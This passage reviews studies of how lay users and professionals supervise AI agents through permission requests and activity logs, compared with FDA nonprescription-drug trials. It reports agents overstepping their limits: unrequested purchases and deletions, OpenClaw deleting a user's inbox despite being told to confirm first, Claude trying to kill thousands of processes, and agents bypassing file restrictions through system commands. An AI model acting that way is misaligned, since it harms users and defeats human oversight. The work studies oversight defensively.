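Staged requests involve some deception, so participants should agree at the start that the trial will include a few, without being told when they will come or what they will be. Knowing this will make some participants more careful than ordinary users, so the results will probably look slightly too good. An independent ethics board should review the requests in advance and rule out cruel ones, such as a false report that someone's savings are gone. When the trial ends, researchers should tell participants which requests were staged and let them withdraw their data.

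The agent may also make real mistakes, so the developer should repay any losses, and an independent monitor should be able to halt the trial if serious harm passes a limit set beforehand. If researchers see a participant about to pay a fraudster, they have to step in and should record that the user failed to stop the payment. Some people should not take part. For example, the trial could turn away a teacher with confidential school emails, as ACCESS turned away people with a history of cancer.

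The people who write to participants have not agreed to be studied. Copying a mailbox does not solve this, because the copy still contains their messages. The log should therefore record only the type of action, the time and the user's choice, and the messages should stay on the participant's device. Researchers can score a staged request without reading anyone's email, because they wrote the request and know the right answer. To judge an unplanned error, they could ask the participant's permission to see that one exchange, with other people's names removed.

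Paying participants a flat fee for each week in the trial, whether or not they use the agent, gives them no financial reason to invent tasks or keep a bad agent running.

### What the logs leave out

A log can show that someone pressed "No", but not why. The person may have noticed that the itinerary was about to go to 400 people, or may have refused in a hurry without reading the request. Someone who pressed "Yes" may have misread the request or been happy to share the itinerary. The time spent on the screen doesn't show the reason either, since a person can look at a request while thinking about something else.

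Researchers therefore have to ask participants about their decisions. At the end of the trial, they could show participants the staged requests again and ask, "What was the assistant asking to do?" and "Why did you say no?" In Opill's breast cancer study, the FDA's reviewers similarly tested how the results would change if correct refusals made for the wrong reason counted as errors. Asking during the trial would teach people what to look for, so if the developer wants earlier answers, it could interview a random half of the participants at four weeks and check whether they then behave differently from the other half.

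The log also doesn't record what people do away from the agent, such as calling the bank or asking a daughter who works with computers. After CUSTOM, a developer should expect critics to ask how many people succeeded only because they had help. It should report separate results for people who decided alone and people who had help. It should also say who helped, because a helpline set up only for the trial, unlike a relative, won't be available after launch.

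## What studies of ordinary people supervising AI agents have found

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which members of the public used an agent at home for weeks while researchers recorded what they did. The closest study is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an August 2026 experiment that put 113 people in charge of an assistant for one simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary to do what the user had asked and seven were overreach.

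### One simulated day, three ways to supervise it

Yan recruited US residents aged 18 to 90 through UserTesting, a service that pays people to try out products, and excluded people who worked in the software industry. Participants earned $10 and took about 11 minutes. In the story, the assistant sorted out the user's inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon, and finished their travel plans in the evening.

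The necessary actions included booking a $35 ride and replying to a dinner invitation. The overreach actions were calling the airport to confirm the flight, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading recent bank transactions, and reading private messages. Each request for approval described the action in plain language and included the amount, recipient or data involved.

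Participants used one of three permission designs:

- With approve-everything, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- With automated review, an AI model had already compared each action with the user's task. It let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven overreach actions. This group had 44 people.
- With standing rules, 35 people first chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Their rules then applied all day. Five harmless actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

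| | Approve everything | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The assistant completed 94.1% of the necessary actions with approve-everything and 96.9% with automated review, and the rate remained high with standing rules, so people did not get these results by refusing everything.

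After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approve-everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules cut the number of requests by about 40% but did not reliably save time, because people spent about half a minute setting them up.

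Under automated review, the model referred every overreach action to the participants, and the assistant could go ahead only if they agreed. The result therefore reflects their decisions more than the software's. Seven of the ten requests they received were overreach, and they approved 46% of the overreach requests.

### Why the standing rules protected people least

People rarely used the rules to forbid actions. They chose "Ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, "Do it automatically" rules allowed 15, and the other 199 went to the user for approval. Users approved 133 of these, or 67%, compared with 40% in the approve-everything group. Users had therefore explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

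A "Never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. The other 25 were reasonably cautious, since they did not know what would happen that day and might have needed the assistant to look something up.

It is less clear why they approved so much afterwards. People who strongly objected to a kind of action may have banned it in advance, leaving more relaxed people to answer the requests. That could raise the approval rate for requests, but it does not explain the low overall score, which also counts the actions that "Never" blocked. Alternatively, people who have just set rules may feel protected and read the requests less critically, but Yan's experiment cannot test this. Some people did act against their earlier views. Before the simulated day, they had said the assistant should never take certain actions,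 but they approved 24 of the 56 that later came up as requests.

People in all three groups reported feeling in control, and none of their ratings differed reliably between standing rules and the other designs. A developer that relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the difference in protection.

Narrower questions may make it easier for people to commit to a rule. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* asked 205 US participants to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with particular tools, such as whether a travel-booking tool could have their passport details. On average, they chose "always" or "never" for about 45% of decisions, whereas only 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment settled anything in advance. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but Yan also suggests narrower rules, such as one covering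 messages to a single person.

But people who commit to a rule do not necessarily choose the right one. The researchers included data that the task did not require in a quarter of the permission questions. They warned participants about this on every question, and had asked about privacy at the start to make participants more careful. Even so, 97% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once, and only 18.7% made appropriate choices for at least 90% of the data types they saw. Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and still shared it 38% of the time when they recognized that it was not.

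Participants also made the opposite mistake, withholding their Social Security number in 46% of the cases where the task required it. Without the data it needs, an assistant may be safe but unable to complete the task.

Even a "Never" rule works only if the software recognises the action it covers. Yan separately tested a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories by reading their descriptions. In a simulation, it failed to block 14% of the tools that a "Never" rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The 113 participants did not face this problem because Yan had sorted the 18 actions in advance.

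### How far the scores fall below a drug target

None of Yan's designs came close to the usual 90% target for a drug's most serious warnings:

| | Overreach blocked | Approximate 95% interval | Blocked, leaving out the airport call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 59.6% | 53–66% | 68% |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 48–60% | 60% |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 33–46% | about 45% |

The intervals are too narrow because they treat every decision as independent. Each person made up to seven of these decisions, and someone who approves the insurance may be more likely to approve the lounge pass. But even if each person's decisions together gave only as much information as one, the upper end of the interval for approve-everything would be about 76%.

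The approve-everything group was also too small to meet the target on any single action. Even if all 34 people had refused the public post, the lower end of the confidence interval would have been 89.7%, just short of the target. Only 27 of them (79%) refused it, which was still the best result for any action in any group.

The comparison with a drug trial is unfair to the participants in one important way, because Yan counted any action beyond the original request as overreach, whereas a drug study counts a choice as wrong only if the person should not use the drug. Some of the overreach was harmless. In the approve-everything group, 88% allowed the call to the airport, which many travellers would welcome, and someone who approves $12 of insurance may simply want it. But leaving out the airport call raises the scores by only six to eight points, and other approvals are harder to defend.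 About a third of that group let the assistant permanently delete a work record they had not asked it to touch.

A developer could separate welcome surprises from mistakes by asking people their preferences beforehand, as Yan did. Outcomes during the day matched those earlier answers about three-quarters of the time with both approve-everything and automated review, and standing rules did no better. A mismatch is not always a mistake, since people may change their minds for good reasons.

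The setting could have biased the results in either direction. No real money or messages were involved, so participants may have clicked through requests that they would have read carefully at home. But they also had more reasons to stay alert than real users would. Yan had told them that their job was to supervise the assistant, they did it for only a few minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, which is probably far more than a usable product would produce.

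Yan also recruited more participants later for the standing-rules group alone, because the original random assignment had left it with only 16 people after exclusions. The late recruits do not seem to have caused the group's poor result. Among the 94 people from the original recruitment, standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than approve-everything, a larger gap than in the full sample.

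### Wanting to be asked

A developer needs to know which actions people want to approve before designing better approval requests. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The students had all used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. They worked with invented files and a test email account in sessions of about 45 minutes.

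OpenClaw found a tuition deadline, wrote an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and checked which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, the students rated several statements from 1 to 5. Ratings for wanting the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. Trust averaged 3.10 for the email and 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks.

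All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first, though sending it was part of the task and most of them considered the email adequate. One acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user regrets that the agent acted without permission, even though it did the job well. Some students also objected to smaller surprises. Eight had not expected OpenClaw to save the schedule as a new file.

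The researchers suggest that people most want to approve actions that they cannot undo and that other people will see. Submitting the wrong assignment would have been more serious than sending a clumsy email, yet the submission check scored only 2.40. But the two tasks differed in several ways. In the assignment task, OpenClaw only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and another agent might have shown a draft before sending anything.

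These students only rated their experience, so the study does not show whether they would have used an approval request well. Yan's results are discouraging. Between 21% and 48% of the people who received a request to approve a public post approved it, depending on the design, even though such a post is visible to others and hard to take back. A product that asks for permission may satisfy users without protecting them much.

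### What the request shows

People can refuse a bad action only if the request gives them a reason to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look fine until the user remembers an earlier instruction. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals, and the agent later asks to send a file containing the full records. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a short request gives no hint of the problem.

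Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four displays:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
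| The same facts, organised around what the action would cause | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Adding information accounted for most of the improvement, cutting unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. It is unclear whether reorganising the same facts helped, because the interval for the difference between the last two displays ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and they note that people may behave differently when unsafe requests are rare.

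People using the best display still let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so it would also miss a 90% target. It takes more effort to use, too. Reading 18 requests in this display, the number that Yan's approve-everything group received, would take about ten minutes, and people who bought an assistant to save time may not put up with that every day.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

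An agent that behaves sensibly by itself may still encounter a website designed to manipulate its visitors. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a consent box that is already ticked. They recruited 22 adults with an average age of 31 and at least some college education. Each person did eight tasks alone. On the other eight, they supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, by watching recordings that they could pause or skip. Letting a recording continue counted as approval.

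Unlike the Opill trial, this study also measured how people did without the product. Averaged across the 16 websites, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when they supervised Operator. The paper reports improvements in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own figures show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Only about 11 people faced each website in each condition, so the results for individual websites are rough.

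Much of this success was due to the agent. In an earlier test without human supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising Operator avoided the first 11 manipulations 98% of the time, but the other five only 54% of the time. That was still better than the 33% that users working alone achieved on those five.

The supervisors often avoided the manipulation without recognising it. They tended to stop the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. When asked, they said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Some said they had looked only at the item the agent picked, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Supervision is less dependable than the avoidance rates suggest, because a person who stops an agent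 for the wrong reason may not stop it the next time.

### Finding mistakes afterwards

A user who approves a bad action may still limit the damage by noticing it later. Many agents keep an activity record for this purpose, with a list of steps and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants knew more about agents than most of the public does.

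The first study used a live agent that could browse the web. Participants asked it to put a pizza in an online basket, collect tuna recipes from a website, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, including ten of the 12 aquarium attempts. In six of those, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

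The next study compared three ways of summarising the record. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants used each design on different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. Their explanations help account for the flowchart's low score. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows the approach but not whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

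The researchers then built the checklist into a full activity record and compared it with the ordinary version. Each participant judged four answers with each design, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose slightly with the new design, from 72.9% to 77.1%, only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. Among those who missed an error, average confidence in their judgment rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new design.

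These participants knew their job was to look for errors, and they could search the web within a loose five-minute limit. Someone who has asked an agent to buy train tickets is less likely to spend five minutes checking them. People at home would probably catch less than the 54% that these participants caught.

People may do even worse when the agent itself has been made to mislead them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% noticed in an experiment with 303 participants.

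Reports from everyday use are consistent with these findings, though they cannot show how often such problems occur. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used software to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 in which people described an agent handling a task in a way they had not wanted. The researchers identified 23 kinds of failure and asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures that users rated most serious were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

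People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. This may be partly because people can't remember failures they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues also found that people recalled few failures until they saw concrete examples. A developer that only asks users whether anything went wrong will therefore hear too little about failures, especially the most serious ones.

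### Do repeated requests wear people down?

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Michael and Roesner warn that the risk is high in the five commercial agents they examined, which mostly depend on asking the user for approval. Software developers do complain of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* links 80 of 290 reports of damaged files to users who had turned approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

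There is little direct evidence on whether ordinary users tire of approval requests. In Yan's experiment, the approve-everything group received the most requests and blocked the most overreach, so more requests did not by themselves lead to worse decisions. But 18 requests over a few minutes are too few to test what happens after several weeks. Participants in that group took about eight seconds per request, but quick answers at the start of a study are not a sign of fatigue.

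Some people check less for reasons other than tiredness. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI tools described checking closely when the stakes seemed high and readily accepting the rest. That is a sensible way to save effort if they judge the stakes correctly. Some also realised only later that they had stopped paying attention.

A long trial would have to separate these explanations, because the developer should send fewer requests if people are tired but explain the consequences more clearly if they misjudge the stakes. The results from Yan and from Hossain and colleagues suggest that making requests clearer deserves at least as much attention as reducing their number. In Yan's experiment, automated review removed almost half of the requests but did not improve people's decisions about the rest.

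### Who and what the studies left out

There appears to be no published trial of agents with older adults or people with limited literacy. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) discusses how agents might respect older people's independence when helping with their care, but it is a conceptual paper with no participants. In the permission study, older participants chose "always share" less often, which might either protect them or limit what the agent does for them. Yan's study accepted people up to age 90, but had only 34 to 44 people in each group, too few to show how the oldest participants did.

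The missing evidence on literacy matters because approval requests are mostly text, and weaker readers had more trouble than others with Opill's condom instructions. The displays that worked best in Hossain and colleagues' study also had the most to read, so they could widen a similar gap between weaker and stronger readers.

No published experiment seems to have let ordinary people use an agent with their own email or money. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study were fairly hesitant to do so, rating their reluctance at 3.85 out of 5. People who do connect their accounts may therefore be more trusting than the average participant in these studies, and worse at refusing when an agent tries to do more than it should. But they know their own affairs, which could help them spot a wrong date or an unfamiliar recipient.

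Few of the studies show whether people manage better with an agent than without one. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* gave people familiar tasks, such as making slides for a ten-minute talk, but had no comparison group because it was meant to explore how people work with agents. Tang and colleagues compared how people manage with and without an agent, but they used mock websites and recordings.

The table below compares the six main studies with an actual-use trial of a drug. None of the six let people decide for themselves whether they wanted the agent, and none set a target threshold in advance.

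| Study | Participants like the public? | Working agent? | Own accounts or money? | Length | Recorded what people did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Partly: no software workers, but no literacy test | No, a scripted simulation | No | About 11 minutes | Yes |
| Pochampally and colleagues | No, computer science students | Yes | No, invented files and a test account | About 45 minutes | Mostly ratings and comments |
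| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | No, technology company employees | In the first of three studies | No | About an hour per study | Yes |
| *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* | Partly: US adults recruited online | No, imaginary tasks | No | About 18 minutes | Choices in imaginary tasks only |
| Tang and colleagues | Partly: a small, well-educated group | Recordings of one | No, fictional details | About an hour | Yes |
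| Hossain and colleagues | Uncertain: volunteers from social media | No, prepared scenarios | No | About 20 minutes | Yes |

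## Whether professionals and company administrators supervise agents better

Yan found that ordinary people approve many actions they should refuse. That is a reason to keep a gatekeeper only if agents do less harm with one. The case for a gatekeeper combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Professionals judge an agent's actions better than other people do.
- Companies impose technical limits that individuals lack.
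- Companies can absorb and repair losses that would hurt a household badly.

Nearly all the evidence comes from programmers, who use agents to write and run code.

### How well professionals judge single actions

The largest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask the user before running a command or work in auto mode, where a classifier decides which commands to block. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

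Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is better evidence of approval fatigue than Yan's 18 requests, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had refused. Also blocking those six would have raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

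Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic calls them professional testers without describing their programming experience. Yan's participants blocked far more, but this doesn't show that lay people supervise better. Those participants knew their job was to supervise and saw many bad requests, while Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw only one, which is closer to real use.

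Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Professionals describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggests. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permission requests in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they checked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is sensible, but it fails if people don't notice which request is dangerous. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read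 anything" when describing work to a three-hour deadline.

Claude Code users approve 97% of single requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most requests are probably harmless, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with an agent's plans than with its individual commands. A consumer assistant might get more scrutiny from its users by showing them the whole plan for a trip before it books anything.

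Interviews with skilled users suggest the same. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, who had sought out heavy users. The developers put effort into instructing the agent and agreeing a plan with it, but they rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, many took shortcuts by assuming the agent had followed the plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming.

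They also tended to trust the agent in areas they knew least about. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble. This is plausible, but they did not interview any such users.

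### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's usage data, which cover hobbyists as well as professionals, show many people handing approvals over to the software:

| Behaviour in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Sessions that start with permission checks switched off | 25% |
| Users who have ever switched checks off, or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who have written a rule letting some commands run without a request | 49.5% |

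Many of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost any code.

Users seem to approve agents' actions automatically more often as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who have completed roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

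The figures fit that explanation, but they do not show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Interrupting works only while the user can still stop or reverse the action. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can take back an email that the recipient has read.

### Who reported the damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not show what the command would do; six reports involved both. One of the uninformative requests was to run "python3 setup.py". Approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains, so even an expert could not judge it from the request alone.

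The researchers give no breakdown of the users' jobs or experience. They found 205 of the reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest on product forums, social media, blogs and a database of security flaws. The agents they name are coding tools, led by Claude Code with 97 reports and OpenAI's Codex with 61. Most of the users were therefore probably programmers, but these data don't separate hobbyists from senior engineers, or employees from people working at home.

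The reports show that people comfortable with code can suffer serious losses. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions went well, and 83 of the reports describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm. They also cannot show that lay users would do worse. Better reviewing might not have helped much, since the software that runs the agent and enforces its permissions contributed to the problem in 218 reports, and the model's own errors contributed in 168.

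### An agent that never asked

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting," but it started deleting her email. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue wrote on X, "I couldn't stop it from my phone," and had to run to her computer. Axios later reported that she lost files on her Mac, but her post refers to her inbox.

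Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox and then ran it on her full one, which was so large that the safeguard failed. Ahmed refers to "compaction effects". When a session becomes too long for the model to handle at once, the software compresses the earlier part, and an instruction can be lost. Among the 290 file reports, 28 involved an instruction lost in this way and 38 involved one that the model ignored. At least ten reports involved both.

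Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, argued that if Meta's head of AI safety has problems, everyone should ask how to delegate to agents safely. But the incident is weak evidence of how well Yue judges permission requests, because the agent never made one. Her mistake was in the setup, where she relied on an instruction that the model could lose when she needed software that would block every deletion until she approved it.

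The poor results on single actions may understate the value of expertise, which may matter more in setting up an agent than in approving what it does. James Wilson, technology editor of a security news show, told Krebs on Security that he would run such an agent only in an isolated environment with strict firewall rules. He thinks many people just start it on their laptop. Security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet, where a stranger could read the owner's passwords and months of private messages. By contrast, about half of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they set limits in advance, and one developer in Dhanorkar's study kept a list of things the agent must never delete.

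But skilled people do not always take this trouble. Another developer in Dhanorkar's study left the default settings alone, and a third used an agent configured by a different team. Limits can also fail after someone sets them. In 77 of the file reports, an agent could avoid a restriction on its file tools by using general system commands. Strict limits may also lead people to remove them. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. No published study seems to have measured whether agents set up by experts do less harm.

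### What administrators add

An administrator can take these choices away from individual employees. In Claude Code, administrators can fix the default approval mode for the whole company, switch auto mode off, and list actions the agent must never take, even at an employee's request. Garner Health, a health company, used such settings to give all 550 employees auto mode. When Anthropic made that mode the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026, it initially let large companies opt in instead, so that their administrators could review the change. Individuals can write their own rules, but they can also cancel a rule whenever it is inconvenient.

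Companies do not always use this power well. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes secure computing, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. About two-thirds were highly confident that they could see the agents in their organisation, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. When an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% block the action automatically, and another 24% log it. A further 38% require a person to approve it, and this kind of reviewer did badly in Anthropic's experiment.

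In the same survey, 65% reported an incident involving an agent in the past year. Another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance put the figure at 47%, and found that agents had exceeded their permissions in 53% of organisations. Security companies, which have an interest in alarming answers, commissioned both surveys, and one of them helped write the questions. Companies that found unknown agents had at least looked for them. The figures also give no rate per agent or per task, so a company with thousands of agents could have an incident every year and still supervise each one better than a household would.

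In December 2025, an Amazon service that helps customers track their cloud spending failed in one region. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon denies that AI caused the failure. It blames "misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand.

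On either account, the company had the means to restrict access but had not used them properly. It now requires review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems, but an individual user has no colleague to provide that review.

Outsiders may struggle to count such incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI was not the cause.

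### Who can repair the damage

Amazon says the December failure affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Few households could limit the damage from a mistake so well. Among the file reports where the outcome is known, users could easily undo the damage in 31% and could undo it with substantial effort in another 29%. In the remaining 40%, at least some of the loss was permanent, including personal data without backups. Companies are more likely to keep backups and employ people who can restore them, but the researchers did not separate companies from individuals, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

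A company can repair some losses by restoring a database, but it cannot take back a leaked password. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 61% reported exposed data and 35% reported financial losses. If the exposed data belonged to customers, they bore part of the loss.

Without safeguards, an agent inside a company can also do far more damage than one in a household. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. Auto mode stopped it. An assistant with a $50 spending cap could not do comparable damage, so a company needs stronger safeguards just to limit its losses to those of a household.

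### The comparison nobody has run

No published study appears to have given lay people and professionals the same agent, tasks and permission requests. The closest study is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People in software jobs succeeded in 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in 26%. A session counted as a success if a classifier labeled the goal as achieved and found firm evidence, such as a passing test.

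Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. Novices at a task succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others.

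That is mildly encouraging for open release, since people usually know their own calendars and friends better than an administrator does. But the study measured whether people got what they wanted, and an agent can do what a user wanted and still delete something it should have left alone. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected it, so the ratings may reflect how the session went.

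An eight-week trial with staged overreach requests, like the one proposed for the everyday assistant, could test all three claims about gatekeepers. Researchers would recruit professionals and people without a software background, and give everyone the same version of the assistant and errands. A random half of each group would set up the assistant themselves, and the other half would use settings fixed by an administrator. Researchers would also give a random half of all participants automatic backups and a helpdesk. They would record participants' decisions and any losses that remained after participants tried to repair the damage.

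The researchers should fix the right answers in advance, because the professionals are among the people being tested and their judgment can't serve as the standard, as a clinician's could in a statin trial. The study needs about 360 people on each side of a comparison to have 80% power to distinguish a 60% success rate on a staged request from a 70% rate. The same 720 people could be used for all three comparisons, as long as the effect of one factor did not depend heavily on the others.

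If lay people with an administrator's settings supervised agents as well as professionals did, the developer could build those settings into the product. Michael and Roesner call limits that apply to every user "product-level" permissions, and warn that users' needs differ, so some people would find them too strict. If only the professionals did well, that would be a good reason to keep the agent inside companies.

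Until someone runs such a study, a developer has little basis for restricting an agent to companies on the grounds that professionals will read the requests. Enforced limits and the ability to repair damage are better reasons, but they apply only to companies that have them. A developer that relies on company gatekeepers should ask each customer which actions its settings block, who reviews the logs, and when it last restored something from a backup.

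## Releasing with an added check in place of the gatekeeper

A company administrator can cap an agent's spending or stop it from deleting files, and the limit holds even if employees never read the agent's requests. A developer could build similar limits into a product that anyone can sign up for. Drug regulators recently added a similar middle option for medicines that people can't use safely with only a label but might use safely with one more check.

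### What a drug company has to show

The FDA (2024) calls this check an additional condition for nonprescription use (ACNU). The company must put it in place so that buyers choose the drug correctly, use it correctly, or both, without a prescriber. The agency declined to list acceptable conditions because technology changes and drugs differ. In its example of an imaginary medicine, Drug X, buyers answer questions on the company's secure website, software works out their risk, and only people whose risk is acceptable can buy the drug.

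Unlike in an ordinary switch, the company must show that the condition is necessary because labelling alone is not enough, and must show how the condition affects people's choices or their use of the drug. The application must also specify what buyers have to do or answer to pass. If the company later sells the drug without applying the condition as approved, the drug counts as misbranded.

At an industry meeting covered by Hayes (2025) in *Convergence*, Theresa Michele, who directed the FDA's nonprescription drugs office, said that a company first writes a complete label, then tests and improves it, and proposes an ACNU only if people still get it wrong. She complained that companies often keep the warnings they like and ignore the rest. The rule could make this worse, because a company that would rather sell through a questionnaire benefits if its label fails. Reviewers therefore need to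 judge how hard the company tried to write a good label.

A drug can be sold without a prescription under an ACNU while its prescription version stays on the market, which helps people who cannot use the technology. The FDA normally wants a meaningful difference between the two versions, such as a different strength or use, but under the rule the ACNU counts as one. The company files a separate application for the nonprescription version. Some companies objected that cheap generic prescription versions would compete with the new product. The FDA replied that roughly 60% of purchases of a switched drug come from people who had not taken it before. The agency estimated the cost of developing a drug with an ACNU at $47.3 million, against $31.1 million without one.

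Companies must report a failure of the check to the FDA within 15 days of learning the basic facts. Failures include cases where someone got the drug without passing the check and cases where someone passed but could not get it.

### No approvals so far

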